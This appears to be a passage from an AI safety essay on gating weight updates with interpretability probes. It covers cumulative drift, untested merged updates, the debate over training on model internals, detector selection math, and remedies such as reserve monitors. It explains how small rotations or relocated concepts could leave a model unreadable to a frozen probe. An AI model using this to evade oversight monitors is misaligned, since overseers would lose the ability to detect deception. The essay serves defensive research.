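A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can approve a large change in small steps. Suppose it rejects any update that rotates the model's direction for deception by more than 5 degrees. Forty-five updates that each rotate it 2 degrees in the same plane would all pass, but together they would rotate it 90 degrees, and the original probe would no longer respond to it.

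How far the steps move the model depends heavily on whether they point the same way. A hundred equal steps in the same direction end 100 step lengths from the start, while a hundred in random directions usually end about 10 away. Tracking the total distance can therefore reveal a consistent push that no single diff shows. Ordinary improvement may also push consistently in one direction, so a large total is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything.

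Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version would expose the 90-degree rotation, but the diff would also contain every legitimate change since then. Old probes may have become inaccurate through ordinary drift, and the comparison can't identify which update caused a problem. A developer therefore has good reason to compare each candidate with the previous version as well. That diff helps trace a change to a particular update, while a limit on the diff against the early version restricts how much change can accumulate. With a total limit of 20 degrees, the updates in the example would trigger a full review on the eleventh round. The developer should adopt a newer reference version only after such a review, because doing so resets the limit without undoing the accumulated change.

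Updates that agents propose in parallel create a related problem. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studied models that keep updating their weights as they process text. One gate tested 113 candidate updates separately against the same base version and accepted them all. The system then applied their sum, which the gate hadn't tested. By the study's measure, the final drift was 0.0862, compared with 0.0176 when the model applied ordinary updates one after another. The study is the closest published experiment to repeated gating of weight updates, although its gate didn't use an internal diff.

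The study's remedy is to test the combined state that the system will use. For a developer with thousands of agents proposing changes at once, this means running the internal diff on the merged model, even if every change has passed separately.

### The dispute over interpretability as a held-out test

A gate's readings may become less useful as an independent check if they influence which models are kept. Researchers argued over a stronger version of this problem in 2026, when the company Goodfire proposed using interpretability in training itself.

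Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on texts that solve arithmetic problems in pirate slang, which teaches it both arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire wants to split each training update into parts with recognisable meanings, then keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. It acknowledges that simply removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model still learns the slang another way. Its principle of "not fighting backprop" means using methods that don't create strong training pressure to work around them. In one experiment, a probe reading a frozen copy of the model supplied a reward for avoiding hallucinations. After long training, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

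Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and that whether training on internals is different is an empirical question. He adds that internals might help specify things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons. He takes no position on whether developers should use these methods in their most capable models.

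Critics who replied to the post wanted to keep interpretability as a held-out test. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check its internals. After training on the internals, there may be nothing left to check. One critic also predicted that developers would adopt any method that seemed useful unless someone had already shown that it caused obfuscation, when developers should have to show that it doesn't.

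Nanda replied that interpretability is a set of tools that can fail separately. For example, a nonlinear probe might still work after a linear one fails. He also doubts that current interpretability is reliable enough to be very valuable as a final test. He later pointed out that reward models, which have long helped to train chatbots, are essentially linear probes on a model's last layer, and that they don't seem to have ruined interpretability. This precedent is useful but weak, because those rewards mostly targeted the quality of answers rather than signs of deception.

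The participants also disagreed about refitting probes during training. Nanda worries that repeated refitting pushes a model to become unreadable by any probe, whereas if the probe is frozen, the developer can still fit a new one after training. A commenter objected that a model that has moved a concept from one linear direction to another will probably do the same after the next refit, since nothing in particular pushes it toward a nonlinear encoding. Experiments on probe training mostly support the commenter so far, although Fel and colleagues, many of them Goodfire researchers, leave open whether this holds for the largest models.

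Goodfire responds to the critics by proposing to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools have to run with little compute, so developers could use sparse autoencoders. Testing can take more time and compute, so developers could use AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire describes this approach as untested and concedes that most current tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues more generally that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, because a developer's ability to measure alignment depends on what stays out of training.

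An accept-or-reject gate falls between these positions. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* considers a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and a test that is 90% accurate. If the test is equally accurate for both kinds of model, half of the models that pass will be aligned:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

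This holds however many models the developer tries, as long as the ideas have nothing to do with the test. The post compares two ways of finding a French speaker. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first who can do it probably speaks French. If a poster offers a large prize for the translation, people who don't speak French will look it up, so a correct translation is only weak evidence that someone speaks French.

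A self-modifying model that never learns the gate's verdicts is like the passers-by, but one that learns from every verdict becomes more like the people who have read the poster. The same post concedes that a weak test helps little when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and these are twice as likely to pass as the rest, only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned.

### Remedies and their costs

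The most direct remedy is to require updates to stay legible, which would reverse the gate's bias toward illegible ones. If legible versions passed 90% of the time and illegible ones 80%, the illegible share in the parallel-lineage example would fall from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in a million after 60 rounds. If 1% of legible lineages also became permanently illegible in each round, the illegible share would settle at about 8%. With the same 1% conversion but equal pass rates, it would reach 45% after 60 rounds and keep rising.

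Favoring legible updates requires a measure of legibility, and each candidate measure has a weakness. A gate could test how well newly fitted probes detect a fixed list of concepts, but a model might keep those concepts readable while its other computations became obscure. It could instead measure how much of the activations a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct, but the part left out might be the part that matters for safety. A strict legibility rule would also block many harmless improvements, so a mild preference for legible updates, combined with closer human review of illegible ones, seems more practical.

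Refitting the probe removes much of the advantage that illegible versions would have under a frozen probe, since many of those versions have only moved a concept to a new direction. Developers should take the labels for refitting from outside the loop. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected can reinforce its blind spots, and the same could happen to a probe refitted on examples from accepted models.

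A gate could protect redundancy by checking that a concept stays detectable after any one of its probes is dropped. This should catch an update that leaves only one working probe. The check adapts the best-performing addition to the greedy gate in *Masked Erosion*. In that study's second setting, the equivalent test on safeguards kept every loop safe, but the share of tasks the agent solved was 35 percentage points lower than under a greedy gate. Locking one essential safeguard also kept every loop safe and lowered the share by only 5 points, but the developer had to know in advance which safeguard was essential.

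Reserve monitors, which play no part in accepting updates, would provide a more independent check. A developer could run them every 20 rounds, for example, and hide the results from the model. How much they add depends on whether they miss the same updates as the gate. If the gate and a reserve monitor each miss 10% of harmful updates independently, 1% get past both, but if they share a blind spot, 10% still do. A reserve monitor also becomes less independent each time its findings lead the developer to discard a lineage, because it is then part of the selection process.

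A developer could limit what a proposer learns from the gate by allowing only a few submissions, requiring a clear margin to pass, or replacing the test prompts regularly. Combining many proposals into one submission would also limit this by reducing the number of verdicts, but it would make the cause of a rejection harder to find. None of these measures changes which updates the gate tends to pass, so parallel lineages could still become unreadable as the ones that pass are copied.

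Before running a long loop, a developer could measure whether the gate accepts unreadable updates more often than readable ones. Rotating a model's residual stream leaves its outputs the same, so the developer could submit many harmless updates in pairs, one rotated and one not. If a gate with frozen probes accepted the rotated versions more often, it would be selecting for a form of unreadability. Refitted probes should give similar results for both versions, so testing a gate that uses them would require pairs that differ in some other way, such as a concept encoded linearly in one model and nonlinearly in the other.
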